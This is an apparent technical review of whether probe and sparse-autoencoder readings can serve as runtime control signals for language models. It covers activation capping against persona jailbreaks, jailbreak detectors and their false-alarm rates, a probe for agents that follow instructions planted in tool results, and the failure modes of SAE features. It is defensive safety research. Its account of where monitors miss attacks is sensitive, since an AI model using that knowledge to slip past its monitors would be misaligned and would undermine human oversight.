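# Interpretability Features as Runtime Control Signals: How Far They Can Be Trusted

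## Probes, sparse features and the control loop

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers have found that fairly simple measurements of a language model's internal numbers can indicate whether a statement is false, whether a situation is dangerous, or whether the model has dropped its usual manner. These measurements were first used for analysis, but developers now also connect them to software that changes the model's computation while it writes an answer. A measurement that triggers or scales such a change is called a control signal. Even if a measurement performs well in offline analysis, it may not stay accurate or useful once software acts on it.

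Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe a system of this kind. Companies train chat models to answer in the character of a helpful assistant, but some conversations draw a model into another character, and sometimes into harmful answers. To measure this drift, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, recorded the internal activity behind the answers, and subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, the Assistant Axis. At every token (a word or piece of a word), software measures how far the model's state lies along this axis. If the score falls below a threshold τ, the software pushes the state back:

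h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In activation capping, h is the model's state, v is the axis, and the dot product ⟨h, v⟩ is the token's score. Suppose v has length one and τ is 10. A token that scores 12 is unchanged, because the minimum of 12 − 10 and 0 is 0. A token that scores 7 gets 3 units of v added, which raises its score to 10.

Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on prompts that use an assigned character to get around safety training. It caused no loss on four tests of general ability. This was the best result of a sweep over layers and thresholds, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts. The chosen threshold is also close to the average score of ordinary assistant answers, so capping probably alters much harmless text. The ability tests are the main evidence that this does little damage.

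### Activations and linear probes

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of layers, with 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. For each token, the network carries a vector of thousands of numbers up through the stack, and each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The vector is called the residual stream, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, such as h above. An edit to the stream reaches every layer above the edit, and it can also reach later tokens through attention, which carries information between tokens.

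A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation. To build one, researchers collect activations from examples that have the property (positives) and examples that lack it (negatives). Logistic regression then learns a weight vector w and an offset b, and converts an activation into a probability:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and b until p is high on the positives and low on the negatives. The other common linear probe takes only a subtraction, the mean of the positives minus the mean of the negatives:

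θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A difference-in-means direction θ gives an activation h the score θ·h. The Assistant Axis is a direction of this type. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proposed using such a direction as a probe, called mass-mean probing, and found it about as accurate as logistic regression. To get a probability, one can keep the direction and fit only the offset b by logistic regression, as *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) does.

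Logistic regression and difference of means can find quite different directions in the same data. Suppose true and false statements differ along one direction, while statements of both kinds also vary widely by topic along an overlapping direction. Logistic regression can tilt its weight vector to cancel out the topic variation, because the tilt separates the classes better. The difference of means connects the centres of the two classes without accounting for the spread. The tilted vector may therefore be better for detecting a behaviour but worse for steering it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found this pattern for two of the three behaviours tested and the reverse for the third.

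### Sparse autoencoders

A probe measures only the property its builder had in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry i:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The vector eᵢ and the offset bᵢ are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so most entries are silent on any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain:

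ĥ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(h) is that feature's reading. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction of the activation. The other term penalises heavy use of features, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out.

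Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. A controller that reads only features would therefore miss up to 35% of the variance. People or other models label the features after training by inspecting the texts on which each is most active. One feature, for example, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images.

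### Steering, clamping and ablation

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. The simplest form adds a direction d, taken from a probe or an SAE, at a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αd

Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value c, whatever its reading was. Templeton and colleagues do this by splitting the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, changing one feature in the reconstruction, and leaving the error alone. The net effect is an addition whose size depends on the reading:

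h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

If a feature is clamped to c = 5, a token where its activation is 0 gets 5 units added, and a token where its activation is 8 loses 3. The same setting can therefore amplify a concept in one context and suppress it in another, which is why *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses plain addition instead. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features outside the range seen in the SAE's training data to get interesting effects. At extreme values, such as a hundred times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

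Ablation removes a feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts the contributions of a chosen set S of features:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ, summed over the features in S

This amounts to clamping each of them to zero. For a feature that is usually active, zero is itself an odd value, and mean-ablation substitutes the feature's average on the task; *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses both versions. Directional ablation, which *AbsTopK* (2025) sets beside clamping, needs no SAE. It deletes everything that lies along a direction d of length one:

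h′ = h − d(d·h)

Feature ablation and directional ablation can give quite different results. If an activation extends 6 units along d but the feature's value is only 4, feature ablation leaves 2 units along d, while directional ablation leaves none.

### Sensor, controller, actuator

A 2023 guide to industrial control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a control loop as a sensor that measures some property of a process, a controller that compares the measurement with a target and computes a command, and an actuator that carries out the command. In activation capping, the process is the model writing its answer. The sensor is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩, the controller compares it with τ and calculates the shortfall, and the actuator is the addition along v.

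Capping measures and steers along the same direction, but a controller can use a separate direction for each. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) learns a "sensing vector" that sets the steering strength, then applies that strength to a different steering vector. Measurement and steering can also happen at different layers. Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 20 of 32 for detecting high-stakes situations, while steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10. A controller that used these layers would measure downstream of where it steers, so each reading would already include the effect of the latest steering.

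A gate is a rule that applies an intervention only when a reading crosses a threshold. *GAPS* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any factor between 0 and 1 that scales the steering at each token, and cites a method that uses a probe's output as that factor. The strength of the intervention can also depend on how far the reading is past the threshold. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) leaves a token unchanged if its score ρ is above a boundary m, and otherwise adds 2α(m − ρ) along the steering direction. Setting α to 0.5 moves the score to m, as in capping, and setting α to 1 moves it as far above m as it was below.

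An open-loop controller fixes its settings in advance and does not use measurements to correct them. Adding αd with a constant α at every token is open-loop control. In a closed loop, the controller's actions change what its sensor measures next. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws this contrast for networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Earlier work held selected neurons at a constant value. The closed-loop version subtracts the current measurement from a target at each step and uses this error to set the steering strength. When the aim is a greater height, the target is twice the starting height. More elaborate controllers, such as the PID controllers common in industry, also use past errors.

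Activation capping is a closed loop, even though each push depends only on the score just before it. The system caps 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, so a push at one layer changes the scores at the next. The tokens produced by the altered computation also become part of the input for every later token.

### From offline analysis to runtime control

When researchers use a probe offline, they are running what NIST calls a monitoring system, in which the sensors are not directly connected to any actuator and a person analyses the values. That person can discard a strange reading, look at the text behind it, or average over many cases. To trace drift, Lu and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens of each response, and then over up to 100 conversations of the same type, before plotting a curve.

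A runtime controller has no such pause. It has to act before the answer is complete, so it cannot average over the whole answer first. For a 500-token answer from Llama, capping at 16 layers makes 8,000 comparisons with a threshold, and nobody reviews any of them. An error in an offline study adds a wrong point to a graph, whereas a runtime error changes the text the user receives and everything the model writes after it. How often an intervention is a mistake depends partly on how rare the unwanted behaviour is. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control textbook, lists matching hazards of feedback in general, which can make a system unstable and carry sensor noise into its behaviour.

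The controller's actions also change later readings. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models away from redundant self-doubt, but pauses steering for a few steps when a probe's score is high, in case a useful check is about to begin. The probe fired at 10% of the points where it took a reading on unsteered reasoning, and at 12.1% under steering. The change is small, and the firing rate alone cannot show its cause. The steered model may have been closer to doubt more often, or steering may have moved the activations in a way that raised the score without any change in what the probe was meant to detect.

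### Five conditions for a control signal

For a reading to work as a control signal, five things have to be true of it.

1. The reading is accurate on deployment inputs. A common measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Bajwa and Poesio trained a logistic probe for deception that reached a perfect 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on, and 0.706 on role-playing scenarios with a different construction.

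2. The reading is calibrated at the threshold used. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rose by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, while a gate with a fixed threshold might start to fire on everything.

3. The reading carries enough information for the decision. Lu and colleagues found that the roles of *angel* and *demon* lie about equally far from the default assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. A controller that sees only the distance has to treat them alike.

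4. Acting on the reading changes the behaviour. A perfect detection score, in the terms of *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), means that the model's internal state already encodes the distinction; whether a push along that direction alters the output is a further question. The reading cannot answer it, because capping brings a low score up to τ whether or not the answer improves. That takes an outcome measure, a judgement of what the model did that makes no use of the reading. For their jailbreak tests Lu and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples.

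5. The reading keeps its meaning after the intervention. Researchers build probes and SAEs on the natural distribution, the activations a model produces on ordinary inputs when nobody intervenes. An intervention can move activations away from it, an effect known here as intervention-induced shift. A token that scores τ because the model is behaving as an assistant and a token that scores τ because software has just put it there give the same reading, though the rest of their activations may have little in common.

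## What a signal must tell a controller

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, but a controller needs more than that because AUROC measures only ranking. A gate also needs a threshold, which determines its detection rate (the share of positive cases that score above the threshold) and its false-alarm rate (the share of negative cases that do). AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant in practice, since nobody would run a gate that fires on half of all harmless requests.

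### Ranking and thresholds

Suppose 5% of harmless requests score higher than every harmful request, and the other 95% score lower. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of harmless requests misses every harmful one.

Some real detectors come close to this. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors based on a model's internal signals against twelve families of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with stored harmless and malicious examples. On Llama 3 8B it had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught 0.2% of those attacks. On Llama 2 7B, its detection rate for the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. With false alarms limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more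 than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

A change that lowers AUROC can improve a gate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained a probe to predict refusals, using an objective that counted only false-alarm rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the chosen threshold, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell. Gao had already inspected the test results, so this is an illustration rather than a recommended method. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a single summary figure computed only over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

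The threshold has to be set on some dataset, and it may not suit others. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on curated instructions, the rate on real users' prompts was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The curated prompts scored lower than real ones, so the threshold was too low. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognise correct medical answers and then rewrote the questions in other styles, such as clinical shorthand. AUROC fell by about 0.10 from a modest 0.78. The best cutoff moved much more, and for one model it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles.

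Strict thresholds also require many harmless cases for calibration. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all m cases miss the top 5% of harmless scores. The chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5% only when m reaches 59. By the same calculation, a developer who wants 95% confidence in a 0.1% false-alarm rate needs 2,995 cases. One of Gao's tests had 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to support even a 10% false-alarm rate. The guarantee also assumes that cases in deployment resemble those used for calibration. In another of Gao's tests, which had enough cases, a threshold meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7%.

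### Rare cases

Even a well-calibrated detector can be wrong in most of its alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Take a detector that catches 99% of bad requests and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Its AUROC is at least 0.98. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is bad, so that a million requests include 100 bad ones:

- The detector catches 99 of the 100 bad requests.
- It also fires on 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999 false alarms.
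- Of its 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, or about 1%.

In general, if a share π of requests is bad, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, the share of correct alarms is:

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

On a test set that is half bad and half harmless, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC would be the same in both settings because it always compares one positive case with one negative case, however rare positives are.

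If 1 request in 10,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct. Alternatively, a controller could send each alarm to a second, slower check, as in two-stage monitoring with probes on Google's Gemini models. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about half of the requests that both checks flagged would be bad. Two checks that read similar activations would probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

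### Repeated checks

A controller that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake. If the false-alarm rate per token is p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless answer of n tokens is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep it to 1% of answers, the rate per token would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

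Errors on neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be independent, because the tokens share a context. Gao gives the limits for any correlation: the rate per answer lies between p and the smaller of np and 1, which in this example is 0.1% to 100%. The lower limit applies if the check fires on all tokens of an answer or on none. The upper limit applies if no two false alarms fall in the same answer, so that each answer gets exactly one. If the check fires on whole blocks of ten tokens, and the blocks are independent of each other, an answer has 100 blocks and the rate is about 9.5%.

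False alarms average one per answer in all of these cases, and correlation changes only how they are spread across answers. When they cluster, fewer answers are affected, but each of those gets many mistaken interventions, and the same kinds of harmless request may be affected every time.

The false-alarm rate per token therefore does not determine the rate per answer. A developer can measure the rate per answer by taking the highest score in each harmless answer and setting the threshold on those maxima, which accounts for any correlation between scores. Gao does this for groups of ten attempts at the same task by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). A probe predicted whether the agent would follow malicious instructions planted in its tool results. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms per group, it caught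 none of the 38 groups that contained an unsafe attempt. Part of this contrast arises because keeping the same false-alarm rate requires a higher threshold for the maximum of ten scores than for a single score.

### The effect of acting

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on what the action does to correct and mistaken alarms. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied this with a critic, a small language model that predicts whether an agent is about to fail. The critic reads the agent's steps rather than its activations, but the arithmetic is the same for a probe. Let p now be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that intervention ruins. The change in the success rate is:

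pr − (1 − p)d

A controller needs to know whether intervening is likely to help, and even an accurate prediction of failure may not tell it that. Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic that predicted agent failures with an AUROC of 0.94. On a question-answering test, undoing the flagged action and letting the agent retry cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. For another agent, they tried six thresholds for intervening, and the best gave a success rate of 54%, compared with 57% without the critic. Intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. If p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it disrupts, then intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks,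 r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention should help if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time in the pilot, and in the full test a warning message raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

A detector may also have a high AUROC because it picks up a distinction that doesn't help with the decision. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 10% of runs failing, and half are hard, with 90% failing. A detector that recognises only task difficulty has an AUROC of 0.90. It gives the same score to a failing run and a successful run of the same task, so it cannot identify which runs to restart. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore splits AUROC into comparisons within and across tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends reporting the within-task figure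 too, and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

### Decision sufficiency

*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) defines what a controller's input must contain for good decisions. The paper's controller responds to a request by asking for clarification, declining, or assisting. Each of these strategies has a loss in each situation, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), that reflects both safety and usefulness. The full state consists of the situation, the policy that applies to it, and the recorded evidence. The controller receives only part of this, for example whether certain SAE features are active.

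Li and Shen compare four levels of average loss, which they call risks:

1. R_full is the lowest loss possible with the full state.
2. R_input is the lowest loss possible with the controller's input, using any rule at all.
3. R_family is the lowest loss possible with that input and an allowed family of rules, such as linear ones.
4. R_fitted is the loss of the rule that training actually produced.

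Each level is at least as high as the one before, and the total excess loss splits into three parts:

R_fitted − R_full = (R_input − R_full) + (R_family − R_input) + (R_fitted − R_family)

The first bracket is the loss from missing information, the second is the loss from restricted rules, and the third is the loss from imperfect fitting. An input is decision-sufficient if the first bracket is zero. When the input has a limited number of values, we can calculate R_input without training anything, by grouping the situations that give the same input and choosing the strategy with the lowest average loss for each group.

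For Qwen2.5 1.5B, with another language model scoring the answers, the four levels were:

| Level | Two features, layer 17 | Sixteen features, layer 19 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full state | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Best rule for the input | 0.494 | 0.398 |
| Best rule in the allowed family | 0.530 | 0.444 |
| Fitted rule | 0.541 | 0.466 |

With two features, missing information accounts for 0.156 of the 0.203 excess, and perfect fitting would recover only 0.011. With sixteen features, missing information accounts for 0.060, restricted rules for 0.047 and imperfect fitting for 0.022. Li and Shen then varied the rules and the amount of fitting data for the sixteen-feature input. Adding interactions between pairs of features reduced the loss from restricted rules to 0.007, and more flexible rules removed it. Increasing the fitting sample from 16 to 144 situations reduced the average fitting loss from 0.130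 to zero. Neither change affected the 0.060 from missing information.

### Why a better controller cannot restore missing information

Two requests from the study show where this loss comes from. Both fall under the same policy on disability accommodations. One asks for a respectful acknowledgement, accessible meeting formats and a referral to the right office. The other asks for a fake clinician's letter. Neither of the two selected SAE features is active on either request, so both give the code 00. Human ratings of the model's answers gave these losses:

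| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acknowledgement and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fake clinician's letter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With the full state, a controller would assist with the first request and decline the second, for an average loss of (0.000 + 0.100) / 2 = 0.050. A controller that receives only the code and the policy has to treat both requests alike. Its best choice is to decline both, including the legitimate one, for an average loss of 0.3125. Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data, as an illustration rather than a typical case.

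A larger network or more training would not help, because any rule gives the same output for the same input. Random choice does not help either, because its expected loss is a weighted average of 0.425, 0.3125 and 0.400, which cannot be below 0.3125. R_input is the minimum over every rule, so lowering it requires a different input, such as more features, the features' strengths instead of on/off values, or the text of the request. As Gao points out, a model computes its activations from its input, so a reading contains no information about the outcome beyond what that input contains. Each later step, from activations to features to on/off values, can only preserve or lose distinctions.

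Comparing situations two at a time can miss a conflict. Li and Shen construct three situations that give the same code and have these losses:

| Situation | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking works for situations 1 and 2, assisting for 1 and 3, and declining for 2 and 3. Any two situations can therefore share a perfect decision, but no strategy works for all three. If the situations are equally common, every rule has an average loss of 1/3. Li and Shen prove that, with m strategies, a smallest conflicting group never has more than m members, so for three strategies it is enough to check pairs and triples. Their one candidate for such a triple in real model answers did not hold up in new tests, so it is unclear how often such triples occur in practice.

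### The SmolLM2 audit

Li and Shen's main test with human ratings used SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open model. They trained two SAEs on its layer 17, each with 16,384 features, from different random starting points. The controller received the policy text and the on/off values of two features. To choose the two features, Li and Shen ranked each feature by how much it alone reduced the loss in 144 situations set aside for fitting.

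The human ratings covered 176 invented situations. Of these, 80 came from the original collection, which overlaps with the policy areas used to choose features, and 96 came from eight new policy areas. The model wrote one answer per strategy for each situation, 528 in total. Two volunteers from the researchers' institution scored every answer from 0 to 3 on safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factuality and overall quality. Safety and adherence each made up 30% of the combined score. The raters saw neither the correct strategy nor each other's scores, then settled 100 larger disagreements together.

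| Situations | SAE | Full state | Features and policy | Information gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 96 from new areas | First | 0.1864 | 0.3030 | 0.1166 |
| 96 from new areas | Second | 0.1864 | 0.2946 | 0.1082 |
| 80 original | First | 0.2155 | 0.2500 | 0.0345 |
| 80 original | Second | 0.2155 | 0.2508 | 0.0353 |

In the new areas, the first SAE's features raised the lowest possible loss by 63%, even with the policy supplied. Each rater's scores alone also gave a positive gap in every row. The gap arises because the selected features do not divide the situations by best strategy. Two on/off values could do so, since they make four codes and three would be enough to name the best strategy for every situation.

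More features narrowed the gap. In the new areas, it fell to 0.0647 and 0.0122 for the two SAEs with eight features, and to zero for both with 32. But the zeros are weak evidence about new requests, because with enough features nearly every situation has its own code, and a rule can store the best answer for each.

The size of the gaps is also uncertain. Li and Shen calculated the losses from one rated answer per strategy and situation, and picking the lowest of several noisy losses tends to understate the true loss. This probably affects the full-state loss most, because the controller with less information averages over groups of situations before it chooses. The true gaps may therefore be smaller. Li and Shen's confidence intervals allow for a different mix of policy areas but not for noise in the answers or the ratings. The losses are not probabilities of harm. With the safety scores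 alone, the gaps in the new areas were 0.0521 and 0.0312.

The audit covers single replies to invented requests, and only SmolLM2 has human ratings. Phi-4-mini, another small model, also showed gaps when two other language models scored its answers, but automatic and human scores for SmolLM2 agreed only weakly (rank correlation 0.379).

The comparison also doesn't show where the useful distinction was lost. The activation may never have contained it, or the SAE may have failed to capture it, as sometimes happens with dictionary features. It may also have been lost by choosing only two features or by reducing their values to on/off. A probe trained on the full activation would avoid the last three problems, but not the first.

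## How reliable sparse autoencoder features are as sensors

In the SmolLM2 audit, the SAE may have failed to capture a distinction that the activation contained. A feature is a good sensor if its concept is present whenever the feature is active, and absent whenever the feature is silent. Precision is the share of a feature's activations where the concept really is present. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences where the feature is active, which is the detection rate under another name. Researchers often combine the two:

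F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature that never fires wrongly but misses half of all cases has an F1 of 0.67, and so does one that catches every case but is wrong half the times it fires. A controller would behave very differently with each. SAE training rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction rather than precision or recall, which leads to several of the failures below.

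### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, in which one broad feature divides into several narrow ones, often occurs in larger dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. A controller that reads only the comma feature misses the other marks. Splitting does little harm if the developer finds all the narrow features. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. A classifier that used both was clearly better than one that used a single feature.

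Feature absorption is harder to notice. Here a general feature survives and seems to work, but it stays silent on particular cases that have a feature of their own. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for *short* is their sum. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- Two features, one for each direction, each have a strength of 1. The sparsity penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ.
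- One feature points along the sum of the two directions and has a strength of √2. The penalty is about 1.41λ.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct *short* exactly with two active features, "short" and "starts with S", or with a single "short" feature that also encodes the initial S. Training favours the single feature because activating fewer features lowers the sparsity penalty. Encoding the S this way never adds reconstruction error, because *short* always starts with S. The "starts with S" feature therefore fires on other S words but not on *short*.

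Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known concepts. The SAE learned one clean feature for each concept when the concepts occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing when both were present.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One feature detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on *short*, where a feature for that word activated instead. Ablating the *short* feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before ablation eliminated this effect. The model therefore had the first-letter information and used it, and a linear probe could read it, but the feature that seemed to represent it had an activation of zero.

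Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Sparser SAEs also tended to have features with high precision and low recall, while denser ones had the reverse, and none matched the linear probe. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place. The test uses first letters, for which the right answer is always known. Nobody can list every instance of deception, so the absorption rate for safety-related concepts is much less certain.

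Sparsity can also remove the specific features and keep the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays off. If k related concepts are active together, such as apple, banana and pear, separate features cost kλ under a penalty that counts active features. One shared "fruit" feature costs λ, plus an error of α² for each concept it blurs. The shared feature is cheaper when:

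λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three fruits, the threshold is 1.5α². On synthetic data, the formula predicted the point of change to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. A "fruit" feature of this kind has good recall for fruit, but a controller can't use it to identify which fruit is present. A controller that had to distinguish one dangerous chemical from harmless related ones would face the same problem.

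### Wrong labels and the coffee feature

Automatic labels come from the texts on which a feature is most active. These texts do not show the cases the feature misses, and several descriptions may fit the same examples.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested how reliable such labels are. The study repeated the main experiments of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and it activated more strongly on text more relevant to coffee. Steering with it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

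Other features did not match their labels:

- A layer 29 feature labelled as references to coffee fired on the letters "coff", including those in *coffin*. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model wrote *casket* instead.
- A feature for exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on the exposure setting of a camera.
- A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was silent on the word *coffee* alone but active on "cup of poison".
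- A feature labelled as mentions of climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Features with similar labels also behaved differently. Layer 18 had five coffee features with slightly different descriptions. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each description, and the matching feature was the most active for only two of the five lists. Some features in other layers had activations above 100 on the marker that opens every text, far higher than on any ordinary token. For these features, a controller that uses the highest activation over a whole prompt would pick up that marker every time, unless its designer excludes it.

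Steering was also sensitive to layer and strength. It worked best in the middle layers, caused chaotic output in early ones and had little effect in late ones. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and tried a few prompts on each, so the study shows that these failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

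Some of these failures come from a feature's label rather than the feature itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was about names of researchers. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) also gives labelling errors as a likely reason for the weak results of SAEs in its steering tests. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead used precision and recall to match features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Features chosen this way, and also checked for their effect on output, steered much better on the AxBench benchmark than earlier tests had suggested. However, this method requires labelled examples, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they can be used without them.

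A plausible label is also weak evidence that training has found a concept the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. When small sets of features were used as classifiers, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The mildest restriction still left considerable room to learn, since each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The results therefore cast more doubt on the tests than on the features.

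### What the dictionary leaves out

Even if every feature is labeled correctly, a controller can miss a concept whose direction the dictionary covers poorly, because no feature represents the concept well and much of the evidence for it stays in the reconstruction error.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much performance probes for harmful requests lose when they use SAE reconstructions. They trained one probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. The second probe performed only 0.0018 worse on test data like the training data, but 0.048 worse on new datasets and new jailbreaks, so testing only on familiar data would have missed most of the loss.

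Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions much more common than others. Each design explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, because rare directions add little to the total reconstruction error that SAEs are trained to reduce. This bias toward common directions makes SAEs poorly suited to safety monitoring, where the behaviour of interest is often rare.

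*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports better figures from a larger and less crowded artificial dataset, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. In the best SAE design, the average feature detected its closest concept with an F1 of about 0.88. But this average leaves out concepts that had no feature of their own. Each SAE had 4,096 features, so at least three quarters of the concepts were left out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because SAEs for language models are also thought to have fewer features than the model has concepts.

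### Dictionaries that change between training runs

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different dictionary of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features recurred when the starting weights changed.

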